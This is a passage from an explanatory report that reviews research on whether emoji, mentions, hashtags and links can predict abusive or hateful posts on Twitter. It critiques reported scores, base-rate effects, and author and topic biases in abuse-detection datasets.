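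The resulting Emoji Sentiment Ranking covers 751 emoji, most of them positive, with an average score of about 0.3. Tweets with emoji were also more positive overall. Of these, 17.5% were negative, compared with 26.1% of tweets without emoji. Counting emoji without considering which ones they were would therefore have weakly predicted positive sentiment in this collection. Two annotators agreed on 64% of tweets with emoji and 58% of those without, which fits the idea that emoji make the tone clearer.

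However, an emoji's average score can hide a split between positive and negative uses. The loudly crying face scores −0.09, which looks neutral, but only 22% of its occurrences were in neutral tweets, while 44% were in negative tweets and 34% in positive ones, presumably because people cry with laughter and joy as well as grief. The score also doesn't isolate the emoji's own contribution, because the annotators judged whole tweets, so an emoji that people often add to soften bad news will get a low score.

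Kralj Novak and colleagues found no significant differences between languages and proposed the ranking for European languages in general, but their figures leave room for doubt. A language's own scores correlated with the overall ranking at 0.83 for English but 0.55 for Spanish and 0.41 for Portuguese, even though each language's tweets had helped to produce that ranking. The tweets also date from 2013 to early 2015, and the meanings of emoji change; many younger users, for example, now post a skull to say that something is funny.

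### Learning from emoji prediction

Go and colleagues had reduced every emoticon to happy or sad. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017), in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment*, kept different emoji separate. They collected 1,246 million English tweets containing at least one of 64 common emoji, removed the emoji, and trained a neural network called DeepMoji to predict which one had been there. A tweet with several different emoji went into the data once for each. DeepMoji's first guess was right 17.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. The 17.0% understates how well it did, because several emoji could fit most sentences.

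After training DeepMoji to predict emoji, the researchers replaced the network's final layer and trained it further on small hand-labelled datasets, a method known as transfer learning. DeepMoji beat the best earlier method they compared it with on all eight datasets, which covered sentiment, emotion and sarcasm. On tweets about the Olympic Games, F1 for emotion rose from 0.50 to 0.61. On two sets of sarcastic forum posts, it rose from 0.63 to 0.69 and from 0.72 to 0.75. The new texts did not need to contain emoji, because the network had learned from predicting emoji how people word their feelings.

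To test whether the variety of emoji mattered, Felbo and colleagues trained a second version only to distinguish positive emoji from negative ones. It did worse on all eight datasets. The gap was small for plain sentiment (86% accuracy against 87% on one set of tweets) but large for descriptions of emotional experiences, where F1 was 0.40 against 0.56. An emoji count discards even more information, because it treats a heart and an angry face the same.

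None of the eight datasets was about abuse. Boy, Ruiter and Klakow tried a similar method with versions of BERT in *Emoji-Based Transfer Learning for Sentiment Tasks* (2021), using three datasets of hateful, offensive or harmful tweets and three of sentiment. In some experiments the model first learned to predict single emoji, and in others it first learned to predict which group an emoji belonged to. One set of groups was based on how strongly emoji were associated with swear words. The table shows the abuse results as macro-F1, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the score for calling every test tweet harmless, calculated from the number of tweets in each class.

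| Task and model | Abusive share of training tweets | Training tweets with emoji | Without emoji training | Best with emoji training | Calling everything harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, German-only model | 32% | 7.2% | 0.450 | 0.730 | 0.405 |
| German, multilingual model | 32% | 7.2% | 0.663 | 0.678 | 0.405 |
| Spanish, multilingual model | 41% | 14.5% | 0.447 | 0.708 | 0.370 |
| Polish, multilingual model | 8.5% | 13.7% | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.464 |

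Boy and colleagues conclude that emoji training helps most when the classes are balanced and many of the tweets contain emoji. The Spanish task meets both conditions, and its score rose by 0.261. But the largest gain, 0.280, came from the German task, which is less balanced and has half the share of tweets with emoji.

That gain also started from a very weak baseline. At 0.450, the German-only model did little better than a program that never flags anything. The multilingual model scored 0.663 on the same task without emoji training, which then added only 0.015. So the 0.280 gain seems to show mainly that emoji training can help a model that has failed to learn the task, and it isn't a good estimate of what emoji would add to a detector that already works. The best German score was below the best published result of 0.768, although the best Polish score beat the previous best of 0.586.

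The sentiment tasks gained little or nothing, even though the method came out of sentiment research. Two of the three had emoji in only about 2% of their training tweets, and Boy and colleagues suggest that having three labels instead of two also made transfer harder. They found that training on one language usually worked better than mixing several, which they attribute to local habits in emoji use. For example, the recycling symbol is rare in European tweets but was among the five most common emoji in their Arabic tweets, where people use it to ask others to share a post.

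Training a model separately to predict emoji is now mostly unnecessary. A large language model learns by predicting the next token in text, so if that text includes social media posts with their emoji intact, it also learns to predict emoji. Anyone can now use such a model to classify the sentiment of a post without training a classifier.

### Why sentiment is a poor guide to abuse

Distant supervision worked for sentiment because people label their own moods. Hardly anyone adds #harassment to their own harassment, so abuse has no equally convenient label. A sentiment classifier can't identify abuse by itself either, because most negative posts, such as those mourning a relative or complaining about a long wait at a clinic, are not abusive. About 26% of the tweets in Kralj Novak and colleagues' study were negative, whereas Founta and colleagues put abusive tweets at no more than 3% of the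 total. The two collections cover different languages and years, but if both figures held on one platform and every abusive tweet was negative, at most about 12% of the negative tweets would be abusive.

Abuse can also be cheerful. Kralj Novak and colleagues asked annotators to estimate the poster's emotional attitude, and people sometimes enjoy abusing others. In an invented reply to a stranger, "Bye bye, safe trip back to your own country 😊", the words are friendly and the emoji scores 0.64 in the ranking, so a sentiment classifier could easily label the post positive. Researchers can also easily miss cheerful abuse when they collect data. Founta and colleagues' filtered tweets all had strongly negative sentiment scores, so a post like this could have entered their dataset only through the random sample.

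Emoji can also be ironic. Clapping hands have a positive sentiment score of 0.52, but they are sarcastic in "three hours late again, well done 👏". Felbo and colleagues acknowledge that an emoji is not always a direct label of emotion, since a positive one may accompany a fairly negative text or clarify an ambiguous one. An emoji count cannot distinguish an affectionate "I hate you 😂" from a friend who has just lost a game from a cruel one posted by a stranger in reply to a funeral photo.

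## Whether counts alone can predict abuse

Symbol counts cannot show what a single post like "I hate you 😂" means, but they might still separate abusive posts from harmless ones on average. Studies often conflate three questions: whether abusive posts contain more or fewer of a symbol than other posts, whether a classifier can detect abuse from counts alone, and whether adding a count improves a classifier that already uses the words. The answer can be yes to one of these and no to the others.

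### From a difference to a prediction

Suppose that 80% of abusive posts on a platform contain a mention, compared with 60% of other posts. A researcher who compared 200 posts of each kind would almost certainly notice the gap. But the probability that a post with a mention is abusive also depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that are abusive. The table applies these percentages to 10,000 posts, once with a base rate of 5% and once in a balanced dataset, for which researchers have collected equal numbers of abusive and harmless posts.

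| | Base rate 5% | Balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts with a mention | 400 | 4,000 |
| Harmless posts with a mention | 5,700 | 3,000 |
| Chance of abuse if there is a mention | 6.6% | 57% |
| Chance of abuse if there is none | 2.6% | 33% |

A mention raises the chance of abuse from 5% to only 6.6% on the platform, and from 50% to 57% in the balanced dataset. Both results follow from Bayes' rule:

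odds of abuse after seeing a mention = odds before × (0.80 / 0.60)

The same multiplier of 1.33 turns odds of 1 to 19 into 1.33 to 19, which are still low, and even odds into 1.33 to 1.

F1 depends on the base rate too. A rule that flags every post with a mention has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 60% in both columns, but its F1 is 0.12 on the platform and 0.67 in the balanced dataset. In the balanced dataset, the rule does no better on F1 than a program that flags every post, which would also get 0.67.

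A count can also predict abuse but add no information beyond the words. Suppose the word "you" appears in 80% of abusive posts and 40% of harmless ones. Suppose also that, among both abusive and harmless posts, 90% of those with "you" and 40% of those without it contain a mention. Mentions then appear in 80% of abusive posts and 60% of harmless ones, as before. But if a classifier already checks for "you", the mention gives it no further information about whether a post is abusive.

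A count that doesn't predict abuse by itself can still be useful alongside the words of a post. Mentions might be equally common in abusive and harmless posts and still help to interpret the word "idiot", which is more likely to be an insult when the post mentions someone than in "I'm such an idiot". Only an ablation, which compares a classifier's performance with and without the count, can show whether the count helps.

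### The London Bridge study

The most favourable result for metadata comes from *Hate is in the air! But where?* (2018), in which Miró-Llinares, Moneva and Esteve built a detector that worked without using the words in tweets. They borrowed from environmental criminology, which studies where crimes happen, and treated each tweet as a small "place" whose features might make hate speech more likely.

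The researchers collected 200,880 tweets over three days after the London Bridge attack of 3 June 2017 by searching for #LondonBridge as a neutral hashtag, #PrayForLondon for messages of solidarity and #StopIslam for Islamophobic ones. They set duplicates aside, and judges labelled the remaining 35,433 messages as hate speech or neutral. The definition of hate speech was broad, covering threats and incitement but also offending "the collective sensitivity". In a check on 100 messages, the judges agreed closely, with kappa between 0.81 and 0.89. After the researchers put the duplicates back, 9,488 tweets, or 4.7%, counted as hate speech.

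The detector was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions. One version used only information about the account, such as its age and number of followers, and did badly, with a precision of 0.03 for hate speech. The other used seven facts about the tweet: how many mentions, hashtags and retweets it had, whether it contained a link or an emoji, its length, and how many minutes after the attack it appeared. The researchers trained this version on 6,638 tweets of each kind and tested it on the other 187,604, of which 2,850 were hate speech. The last row of the table, which is not in their paper, shows the scores a program would get by calling every test tweet neutral.

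| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Neutral tweets | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average, weighted by class size | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Same average for calling everything neutral | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The headline F1 of 0.92 is an average that almost entirely reflects neutral tweets, which made up 98.5% of the test set. For hate speech alone, F1 was 0.17. The detector caught 2,453 of the 2,850 hateful tweets but also flagged 24,078 neutral ones, so about ten in eleven flags were wrong. Later work has repeated the averages without this breakdown. Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters*, describe a precision of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.92 as "impressive results".

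Miró-Llinares and colleagues compare their 0.92 with the 0.90 that Davidson and colleagues reported for a detector based mainly on words, and conclude that metadata works at least as well. For hate speech alone, Davidson and colleagues' detector had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61, which give an F1 of 0.51, three times the metadata detector's 0.17. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the metadata detector, because balancing the training data left all the surplus neutral tweets in the test set, so only 1.5% of the tweets there were hateful. If 4.7% had been hateful, as in the full sample, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 0.25 and an F1 of about 0.38.

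Catching 86% of hateful tweets while flagging 13% of neutral ones is still far better than guessing, but surface signals seem to have contributed little. The researchers measured a variable's importance by the share of the forest's decision points that used it. Retweets scored 0.41 and length 0.34, followed by hashtags and time since the attack at 0.08 each, links at 0.05, and mentions and emoji at 0.02 each. The four surface signals total 0.17. These scores may slightly understate the importance of links and emoji, since importance scores tend to favour variables with many possible values and the forest used only the presence or absence of a link or an emoji.

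The retweet count is the most important variable, but a moderation system could not use it when detection would matter most, because a new tweet has no retweets. By the time a hateful tweet has thousands of retweets, many people have seen it.

Duplicates are a more serious problem. The 200,880 tweets contained only 35,433 different messages, so each message appeared about 5.7 times on average. The hateful tweets in the training and test sets add up to exactly 9,488, so the researchers had put the copies back before they split the data. They describe a random split but mention no step to keep copies of a message together. Copies of one retweet have the same length, hashtags, mentions, link and emoji, and almost the same retweet count. If some copies were in the training set and others in the test set, the forest could score well by matching test messages to their copies in the training set.

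The one decision tree that the paper prints fits this explanation. It labels a tweet as hate speech if it has between 6,907 and 8,138 retweets, appeared more than 262 minutes after the attack and is longer than 107 characters. One or two viral tweets could easily fall within such a narrow band of retweets, but it is hard to see why hate speech in general would do so.

The search terms also limit what the study can show about hashtags, because nearly every tweet in the sample must have had at least one. The researchers therefore could not compare tweets with and without hashtags. If people who used #StopIslam that weekend also tended to add several other tags, the forest could have learned that pattern, which might not hold after another event. Miró-Llinares and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generalise their findings to all events on Twitter.

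### Surface signals against length and swear words

Alharthi and colleagues tested a larger set of features on 153,144 replies to tweets from 2,367 accounts. About 16% of the replies were abusive. They gave their classifiers information about both the reply and the tweet it answered, and used a random forest to rank the features. Among the text features, the reply's length in characters, average sentence length, number of common function words and word count ranked highest. Counts of links, hashtags and mentions ranked among the lowest, both for the reply and for the original tweet.

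Every post in this dataset was a reply and normally began with a mention that Twitter had added, so having at least one mention could hardly distinguish abusive replies from harmless ones. Links and hashtags did not have this problem but still ranked near the bottom.

Alharthi and colleagues were surprised that length mattered so much. The labels, which came from Google's Perspective API with a manual check of their reliability, may explain why. *Will I Get Hate Speech?* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper with the same number of abusive replies, reports adjusting for text length and labelling a reply abusive if it scored above 0.1. It interprets this threshold as meaning that at least 10% of the words are abusive. This description is puzzling because Perspective does not normally work by counting words. But if the labels did depend on the share of abusive words,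 length would predict them because it had helped determine them. For example, one insult would get a five-word reply labelled abusive, but not a 20-word reply.

The table shows F1 for some of the feature sets. "Meta" features describe the text without reproducing it, and "tweet" features include sentiment scores and retweet counts. The last row shows the score for flagging every reply, calculated from the 16% base rate.

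| Features | Logistic regression | Random forest | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Text of the reply and the original tweet | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Meta features only | 0.34 | 0.83 | not tested |
| Both texts and meta features | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Both texts, meta and tweet features | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Flagging every reply | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

With meta features alone, the random forest scored 0.83, almost as high as its score with the text of the reply. But the meta features included counts of hateful, abusive, negative and positive words, so the result doesn't show that a detector can work without information about the words. With the same features, logistic regression did little better than flagging everything.

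The highest score in the study, 0.91, is hard to interpret. It came from logistic regression with meta and tweet features, which scored 0.34 and 0.53 separately. Adding account features lowered the score to 0.56, and a different classifier scored only 0.52 with the same meta and tweet features.

Swear words also dominated in an older study based on human labels. In *A Streaming Machine Learning Framework for Online Aggression Detection on Twitter*, Herodotou, Chatzakou and Kourtellis (2020) built a detector that updates with each newly labelled tweet. They used the larger version of Founta and colleagues' dataset and removed the tweets labelled as spam, which left about 86,000 tweets, 37% of them abusive or hateful. The detector separated abusive and hateful tweets from normal ones with an F1 of 0.91.

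The features Herodotou and colleagues used included the numbers of hashtags, links and words in capitals, but they do not list any of these counts among the leading features. The most important feature was the number of swear words, followed by negative sentiment, words per sentence, word length, the age of the account and the number of posts the user had made. Removing spam may have affected this ranking, since links and hashtags are probably more common in advertising than in ordinary tweets.

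This report does not count capitals as a surface signal, but they are an example of a clear difference that predicts abuse only weakly. Abusive tweets averaged 1.84 words in capitals and normal tweets averaged 0.96. With tens of thousands of tweets, chance cannot plausibly explain that gap. But the standard deviations were 3.27 and 2.10, so individual tweets vary far more than the averages differ, and many normal tweets have more words in capitals than a typical abusive one. Swear words separated the groups much better, averaging 2.54 in abusive tweets and 0.10 in normal ones.

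Even swear words and negative sentiment, the strongest predictors, ranked that high partly because of how the tweets were chosen. Founta and colleagues had used both to select some of the tweets, so both were bound to be useful to a detector trained on that dataset.

### What counts add to a language model

A platform that already uses a language model may gain little by adding counts. Adding metadata to Founta, Chatzakou and colleagues' neural network raised its AUC by only 0.01, and that metadata included much more than counts.

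The BERT results from Alharthi and colleagues seem more encouraging. Adding meta features to the two texts raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.74, and adding tweet features as well raised it to 0.82. But these feature groups also contained counts of hateful words and the sentiment of the reply, and the study did not test hashtag, mention and link counts separately, so we can't tell how much those three contributed, if anything. They also describe MetaBERT, an earlier model that combines text with Twitter metadata. It scored about as well as other language models, and its improvements were not statistically significant.

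A 2021 contest provided a more direct test. Teams had to identify people who spread hate speech, using 200 tweets from each person. In *Detection of Hate Speech Spreaders with BERT*, Dukić and Kržić (2021) first checked five signals in the training tweets. Hashtags, retweets, links and emoji differed noticeably between people who spread hate speech and those who didn't, but mentions did not, so they dropped mentions. They then gave a logistic regression BERT's output and three yes-or-no features for hashtags, retweets and links.

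On the 100 test authors, accuracy rose from 74% to 75%, a gain of one correctly classified author that could easily be luck. Dukić and Kržić tried six ways of extracting information from BERT, and with logistic regression the three features added between zero and three points. Their design left the features little room to improve accuracy, because the organisers had replaced hashtags and links with placeholder tokens that were already in BERT's input. They also joined tweets into blocks of 20 before computing the features, and most people will use a hashtag or a link at least once in 20 tweets.

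A better test would compare a current language model given only the unaltered post with the same model given the post and the four counts, using authors and topics absent from the training data. None of these studies did that. There is little reason to expect the counts to help much, since the model already receives every emoji, hashtag, mention and link as part of the text.

### When a few authors write most of the abuse

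Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, tested classifiers on a popular dataset of sexist, racist and other tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. A logistic regression based on short character sequences reached an F1 of 0.71. Without those sequences, a classifier that used counts of mentions, hashtags and links, along with many other features, reached 0.65. These included the number of blacklisted words and facts about the author, such as account age, number of followers and username length, so the result does not show how well the counts alone would predict abuse.

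Klubička and Fernández then found that one user had written 1,927 of the 1,942 racist tweets still available, and that two others had written 1,320 and 964 of the 3,126 sexist ones. Together, these three users wrote about 83% of the hate speech. An account's age and follower count change little between tweets, so a classifier could use them to recognise these three users without learning anything about hate speech.

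Counts of emoji, hashtags, mentions and links can identify individual people, because posting habits differ. In an invented dataset of 1,000 abusive posts, two authors wrote 650 and put a link in 90% of them. Everyone else, abusive or not, uses links in 20% of posts. Links then appear in 65.5% of abusive posts and 20% of harmless ones, which looks like strong evidence that abusers in general post more links. Without the two authors, the rate is 20% in both groups.

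The usual random split of posts into training and test sets will not reveal this. The two authors will appear in both sets, so the link feature will seem to work on new data, but it will stop working on posts by other people. Researchers can avoid the problem by putting all of an author's posts in the same set.

This may explain an otherwise odd result from Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018), in *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*. They compared users who had posted hate speech with users who had not, in English, Portuguese and German, and found no characteristic that clearly separated them. Yet adding user features to a classifier based on words and characters raised the average F1 for English from 0.83 to 0.86. The features covered gender, followers and friends, activity and profile settings, but not surface signals. Adding all of them brought no improvement for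 Portuguese or German.

The English tweets came from Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The comparison of users counted each person once, so three prolific authors barely affected it, but the classifier learned from every tweet they wrote. Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck suggest that the size of the datasets explains the different results. The classifier could also have learned to recognise authors, and the experiment can't rule this out as an explanation. In Portuguese, follower and friend counts helped a little when the researchers added them without the other features.

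Author bias affected more sophisticated models too. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) re-examined the two methods with the best reported results for detecting hate speech on Twitter. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, note that two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's data and appear in both the training and test sets. They also note that Arango and colleagues showed that both methods had overfitted to authors. In the extended version of their study, Arango and colleagues write that leading systems achieve almost perfect scores, but only within specific datasets.

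Newer detectors can still learn who wrote a post. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) reports that a second program could identify authors from the internal representations of trained hate speech models. Training the models to detect hate speech left the identifying information in place on Reddit data and made it easier to extract on Twitter data.

### Topics and the way researchers search

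Topics can skew a classifier's predictions much as authors do. Waseem and Hovy searched for slurs and for terms from heated arguments, including "MKR" (the Australian cooking contest *My Kitchen Rules*), whose female contestants attracted sexist remarks. Klubička and Fernández found that about 13.6% of the sexist tweets contained the programme's hashtag or account name. People who tweet about a television show usually add its hashtag, so a classifier trained on this data could learn to associate the presence of any hashtag with sexism. It would then be more likely to label fans' tweets about any programme as sexist, including harmless ones.

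Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, studied this kind of bias across several popular datasets. For Waseem and Hovy's data, they used PMI to find the words most strongly associated with hate speech. Yin and Zubiaga report that these included "football" and "announcer". Neither word is hateful, but many of the sexist tweets collected by the search were about women who commentate on sport.

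Wiegand and colleagues conclude that scores on popular datasets are much lower than published in realistic settings where researchers have reduced such biases. They found the strongest biases in datasets collected by searching for particular terms or topics, and in those with a lot of implicit abuse. When a post contains no slur, a classifier has little explicit evidence to learn from, so it tends to rely on the topic instead. This also affects how well detectors work on other datasets. According to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), models trained on explicit abuse from less biased samples did well on similar datasets, while features learned from implicit abuse and biased samples usually did not generalise.

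A hashtag count is especially likely to reflect how the posts were collected. If researchers find abusive posts by searching for hashtags and then add harmless posts from a random sample, every abusive post will have a hashtag and many harmless ones won't, so the count will be an excellent predictor in that dataset. Using the same search for both groups removes this artefact, but the results will then apply only to posts with those hashtags.

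Searching for posts by keyword also changes the base rate of abuse in a dataset. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three datasets, including those of Davidson et al. and Founta et al., and finds far more offensive and abusive posts in all three than on social media in general. The difference is smaller in Founta et al.'s data because most of it came from a random sample. The study also finds that keyword searches lower the share of offensive posts that are abusive, since they bring in many posts that only contain a rude word. Annotators may misjudge some of these posts, particularly if they don't know the author's dialect.

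*HateDay* (2024) avoided keyword searches by building a dataset that represents everything posted on Twitter in a single day. Hate speech detectors performed poorly on it. A major reason was that many of the posts they rated most likely to be hateful were only offensive, which lowered precision. The Perspective API often beat academic models that had outperformed it on traditional datasets, so a lead on those datasets is weak evidence that a detector, or a feature such as a hashtag count, will help on a real platform.

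## Mentions, hashtags and links taken one at a time

A study that puts every count into one classifier can't show what each signal contributes. Mentions, hashtags and links have little in common except that they are easy to count, and people use all three for both hostile and friendly reasons.

### Mentions

Twitter users usually have to mention a stranger if they want that person to see an insult, but they also have to do this to thank, defend or correct someone they don't know. Abuse aimed at a whole group doesn't need a mention.

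*Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) compared hate speech directed at a particular person or organisation with generalised hate speech about a group. Directed hate was more personal and angrier. On average, words expressing anger made up 7.6% of a directed hate tweet, 3.6% of a generalised one and 0.9% of an ordinary tweet. Generalised hate had more words about religion, killing and large quantities, and used "they" far more than "we". A detector that relied on mentions would probably miss much of the generalised hate.

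These data can't show how often hateful tweets contain a mention, because the researchers required one. They searched a 1% sample of Twitter for a short list of hateful terms and kept tweets that the Perspective API scored as toxic and as likely attacks. They then discarded every tweet that lacked either an @ or a word such as "you" or "ur". This procedure supplied 28,318 of the 29,086 directed tweets.

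At least half of the 2,543 generalised tweets came from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and everything ElSherief and colleagues took from it concerned religion. These were probably tweets labelled racist, and one user wrote nearly all the tweets with that label. Some of the contrast between directed and generalised hate may therefore reflect that person's habits.

*Peer to Peer Hate* (ElSherief, Nilizadeh and colleagues, 2018) used the same procedure to study the people involved, and defined the target of a hateful tweet as the account it mentions. Annotators checked 1,000 of the tweets and judged 94.3% to be attacks on the mentioned account. That figure applies only to tweets that had already passed every filter. A mention, "you" and a slur are not enough to identify an attack. One of the paper's examples is a reply that contains all three but objects to racism. It criticises someone who seems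 to think they can use a racial slur and get away with it by apologising.

Abuse was also concentrated on certain people. Of the 27,330 hateful tweets, 449 targeted one account and 210 targeted another, and verified accounts were 40% more common among targets than among Twitter users in general. A classifier could learn to treat even messages of support for these people as probable abuse unless placeholder tokens replace the account names.

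*Trollslayer* (García-Recuero, Morawin and Tyson, 2018) collected tweets that mentioned likely victims of abuse and had 163 people label them. A tweet counted as abusive only if the votes for that label outnumbered the votes against by at least two. Of about 14,200 tweets, 2,469 were abusive, 9,809 acceptable and 1,912 undecided.

All these tweets had at least one mention, so mentions could separate abusive tweets from acceptable ones only by their number. García-Recuero and colleagues expected abusive tweets to mention more people, but found that they mentioned fewer. This may be partly because annotators find it harder to recognise a personal attack when a tweet names several people. The three tweets that the researchers print as examples of evenly split annotator votes mention two, four and six users.

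The accounts that sent abusive tweets also replied to others more often. But replying is a habit of the account, and many harmless users mostly reply. The researchers show this difference in a graph and give no averages, so its size is unclear.

In *Mean Birds*, Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2017) labelled users instead of single tweets. Workers read five to ten of a user's tweets and labelled the user as an aggressor, a bully, a spammer or normal. An aggressor had posted at least one tweet meant to harm or insult others. A bully had done so repeatedly on the same topic, against people who might not be able to defend themselves easily. Among about 1,300 labelled sets of tweets, there were 58 bullies and 43 aggressors.

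In *Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media* (2019), a longer study with the same number of labelled tweets, bullies averaged the fewest mentions, 0.14, though they might be expected to mention people most. Aggressors averaged 0.19, spammers 0.38 and normal users 0.74. The figures are labelled as maximums in the study, but some are lower than the medians beside them, so they are presumably averages.

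Retweets may account for much of the gap in mentions, because a retweet normally adds a mention of the original poster. Normal users averaged 0.57 retweets and bullies 0.09. If every retweet added one mention, the remaining mentions would average 0.17 for normal users and 0.05 for bullies. The bullies' favourite hashtags also included #feminismisawful, which suggests that many of them were attacking feminists in general and had no one specific to mention.

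Even so, a detector can learn to rely on mentions. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained BERT on 5,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. For each tweet BERT misclassified, they identified the training tweets that had most influenced the prediction, and then the tokens that made those training tweets influential. Apart from words in the hate speech lexicon, the most common of these tokens were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". BERT's tokenizer separates the @ from the account name, so the model receives the same "@" token for every mention.

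Pezeshkpour and colleagues then masked each token in the tweets containing it and recorded how often the model's prediction changed. Masking "@" changed 10.5% of predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random token. But masking "the", which is not a sign of hostility, changed 12.7%. Masking "you" changed 13.6% and masking "white" changed 33.3%. Some tokens may also occur several times in a tweet, so masking them could remove more text than masking one random token.

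The experiment shows that the model used "@", but not that mentions made it predict abuse, because the reported percentages don't separate tweets whose predicted label changed from toxic to harmless from those that changed the other way. The researchers also used PMI and a similar measure to score how strongly each token was directly associated with the labels. They name "is", "trash", "the" and the full stop as ranking highly, but not "@".

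A mention may be a better sign of conversation than of abuse. In *Implicit Crowdsourcing for Identifying Abusive Behavior in Online Social Networks*, Osho, Tucker and Amariucai (2020) used tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset to predict whether a follower would like, share or answer a post. The presence of a mention was the third most useful predictor of these reactions for abusive and hateful posts, and the second most useful for normal posts.

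### Hashtags

Abusive posts could contain more or fewer hashtags than other posts, depending on the kind of abuse in a dataset. People who organise a campaign against someone need an audience, which a hashtag helps them find, whereas someone who insults a stranger in a reply needs only that stranger to read it.

In the data from Chatzakou and colleagues, abusive users used more hashtags than normal users. Bullies averaged 2.86 per tweet, aggressors 2.63, spammers 2.04 and normal users 1.81. The researchers suggest that abusive users add hashtags to spread their attacks to more people.

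The way they collected the tweets offers a simpler explanation. The data combined a random sample of a million tweets with 650,000 tweets containing at least one of 309 hashtags. These were #GamerGate, the tag of a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, and 308 others that had appeared in the same tweets as it. Workers labelled equal numbers of tweet sets from each part, and 95% of the bullies and aggressors came from the hashtag part. Almost all the abusive users were therefore in the study because they had used one of these hashtags, while many normal users came from the random sample.

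The researchers had also removed anyone who averaged more than five hashtags per tweet, because they were probably spammers. If some of those people were abusive, the data understate how many hashtags abusive users post.

*Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media* includes two further groups that help to separate hostility from interest in a topic. One group tweets about the NBA, the American basketball league, and the other argues about the gender pay gap at the BBC. The table shows averages per tweet.

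| Group | Hashtags | Links | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamergate | 3.47 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| NBA | 3.33 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| BBC pay | 2.57 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Random sample | 2.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Basketball fans used nearly as many hashtags as the Gamergate group, although the study found almost no hateful behaviour among them. The BBC argument was more hostile than the basketball talk but had fewer hashtags. In these data, a high hashtag count is a better sign of participation in an organised discussion than of abuse.

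Studies that did not search by hashtag found the opposite association. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018) found that hateful users put fewer hashtags in their tweets than normal users did, and that accounts Twitter had suspended used fewer than active accounts. The researchers caution that the result may not hold for Twitter in general, because they did not look for trending topics or popular hashtags. García-Recuero and colleagues collected tweets sent to likely victims and found that the abusive tweets had hardly any hashtags.

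The specific hashtags in a post can be much more informative than the number of hashtags. #feminazi, itself an insult, was among the five most popular tags for bullies, but #brexit was among the top five for both aggressors and normal users. People use other tags to show that they belong to a community, without expressing an opinion about anyone.

A tag that looks hateful can still mislead researchers. Chatzakou and colleagues give #IStandWithHateSpeech as an example of the hateful tags on their list. In *Hate Lingo*, ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets with that tag and three others, #whitepower, #blackpeoplesuck and #nomuslimrefugees, which they chose as the most hateful of 13 candidates in use. Of the 887 tweets they collected this way, 597, or two-thirds, had #IStandWithHateSpeech. When the researchers read these, they found people discussing hate speech, often to argue that the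 law should allow it, rather than attacking a group. They left all 597 out of most of their analysis.

They kept every tweet with the other three tags. People also use such tags to report on a campaign or to oppose it, which researchers call counter-speech. Consider three invented posts:

- "Not one more family in our town. #nomuslimrefugees"
- "Police are investigating threats posted under #nomuslimrefugees."
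- "To everyone posting #nomuslimrefugees: my neighbours fled a war, and they are welcome here."

Only the first is hostile to refugees, but each has one hashtag, and it is the same hashtag.

The mix of attacks, reports and counter-speech under a hashtag can also change quickly. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 posts with the invented tag #CloseTheHostel in its first week, 850 of which are attacks. They add 1,000 posts without the tag, 20 of which are abusive. A classifier that flags every post with the tag would have a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.98 on this dataset. A month later, residents start using the tag to defend the people in the hostel, and only 200 of every 1,000 posts with it are attacks. Precision falls to 0.20, and many of the people the classifier flags are now objecting to the abuse.

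For the 2019 SemEval contest, Chiril and colleagues collected more training data by searching for hashtags, which had proved informative. They chose tags common in hateful tweets, such as #buildThatWall, tags common in harmless ones, such as #refugees, and tags common in tweets that their classifier had got wrong, such as #deportThemAll and #withImmigrants. The search added almost 27,000 tweets to the original 13,000.

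They trained one of their systems once on the original dataset and once on the larger one, so readers can see what effect the extra tweets had.

| Training data | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on the official test | Macro-F1 on the official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 71.1% | 45.0% | 0.393 |
| With tweets collected by hashtag | 92.4% | 44.8% | 0.388 |

In cross-validation, which tests a system on parts of the data held back from training, the extra tweets raised accuracy by 21 points, but they made no useful difference on the official test. All of the team's systems did badly on that test, so the hashtag search did not cause the low scores, but it did make the system look far better in cross-validation than it was.

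Chiril and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the new tweets. If they gave each tweet the label that usually went with its hashtag, the classifier could score well in cross-validation from the hashtags alone. Even if people read and labelled every tweet, a search for #buildThatWall will return mostly one side of the argument and a search for #refugees more of the other, so the hashtag will predict the label unusually well. Researchers can check for this by training without any posts that contain a given hashtag, then testing on those posts.

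### Links

A link leads far more often to a news story, a shop or a friend's photos than to a video mocking someone or a page listing their home address. Posts that advertise something usually need a link, but a person can insult a stranger without one.

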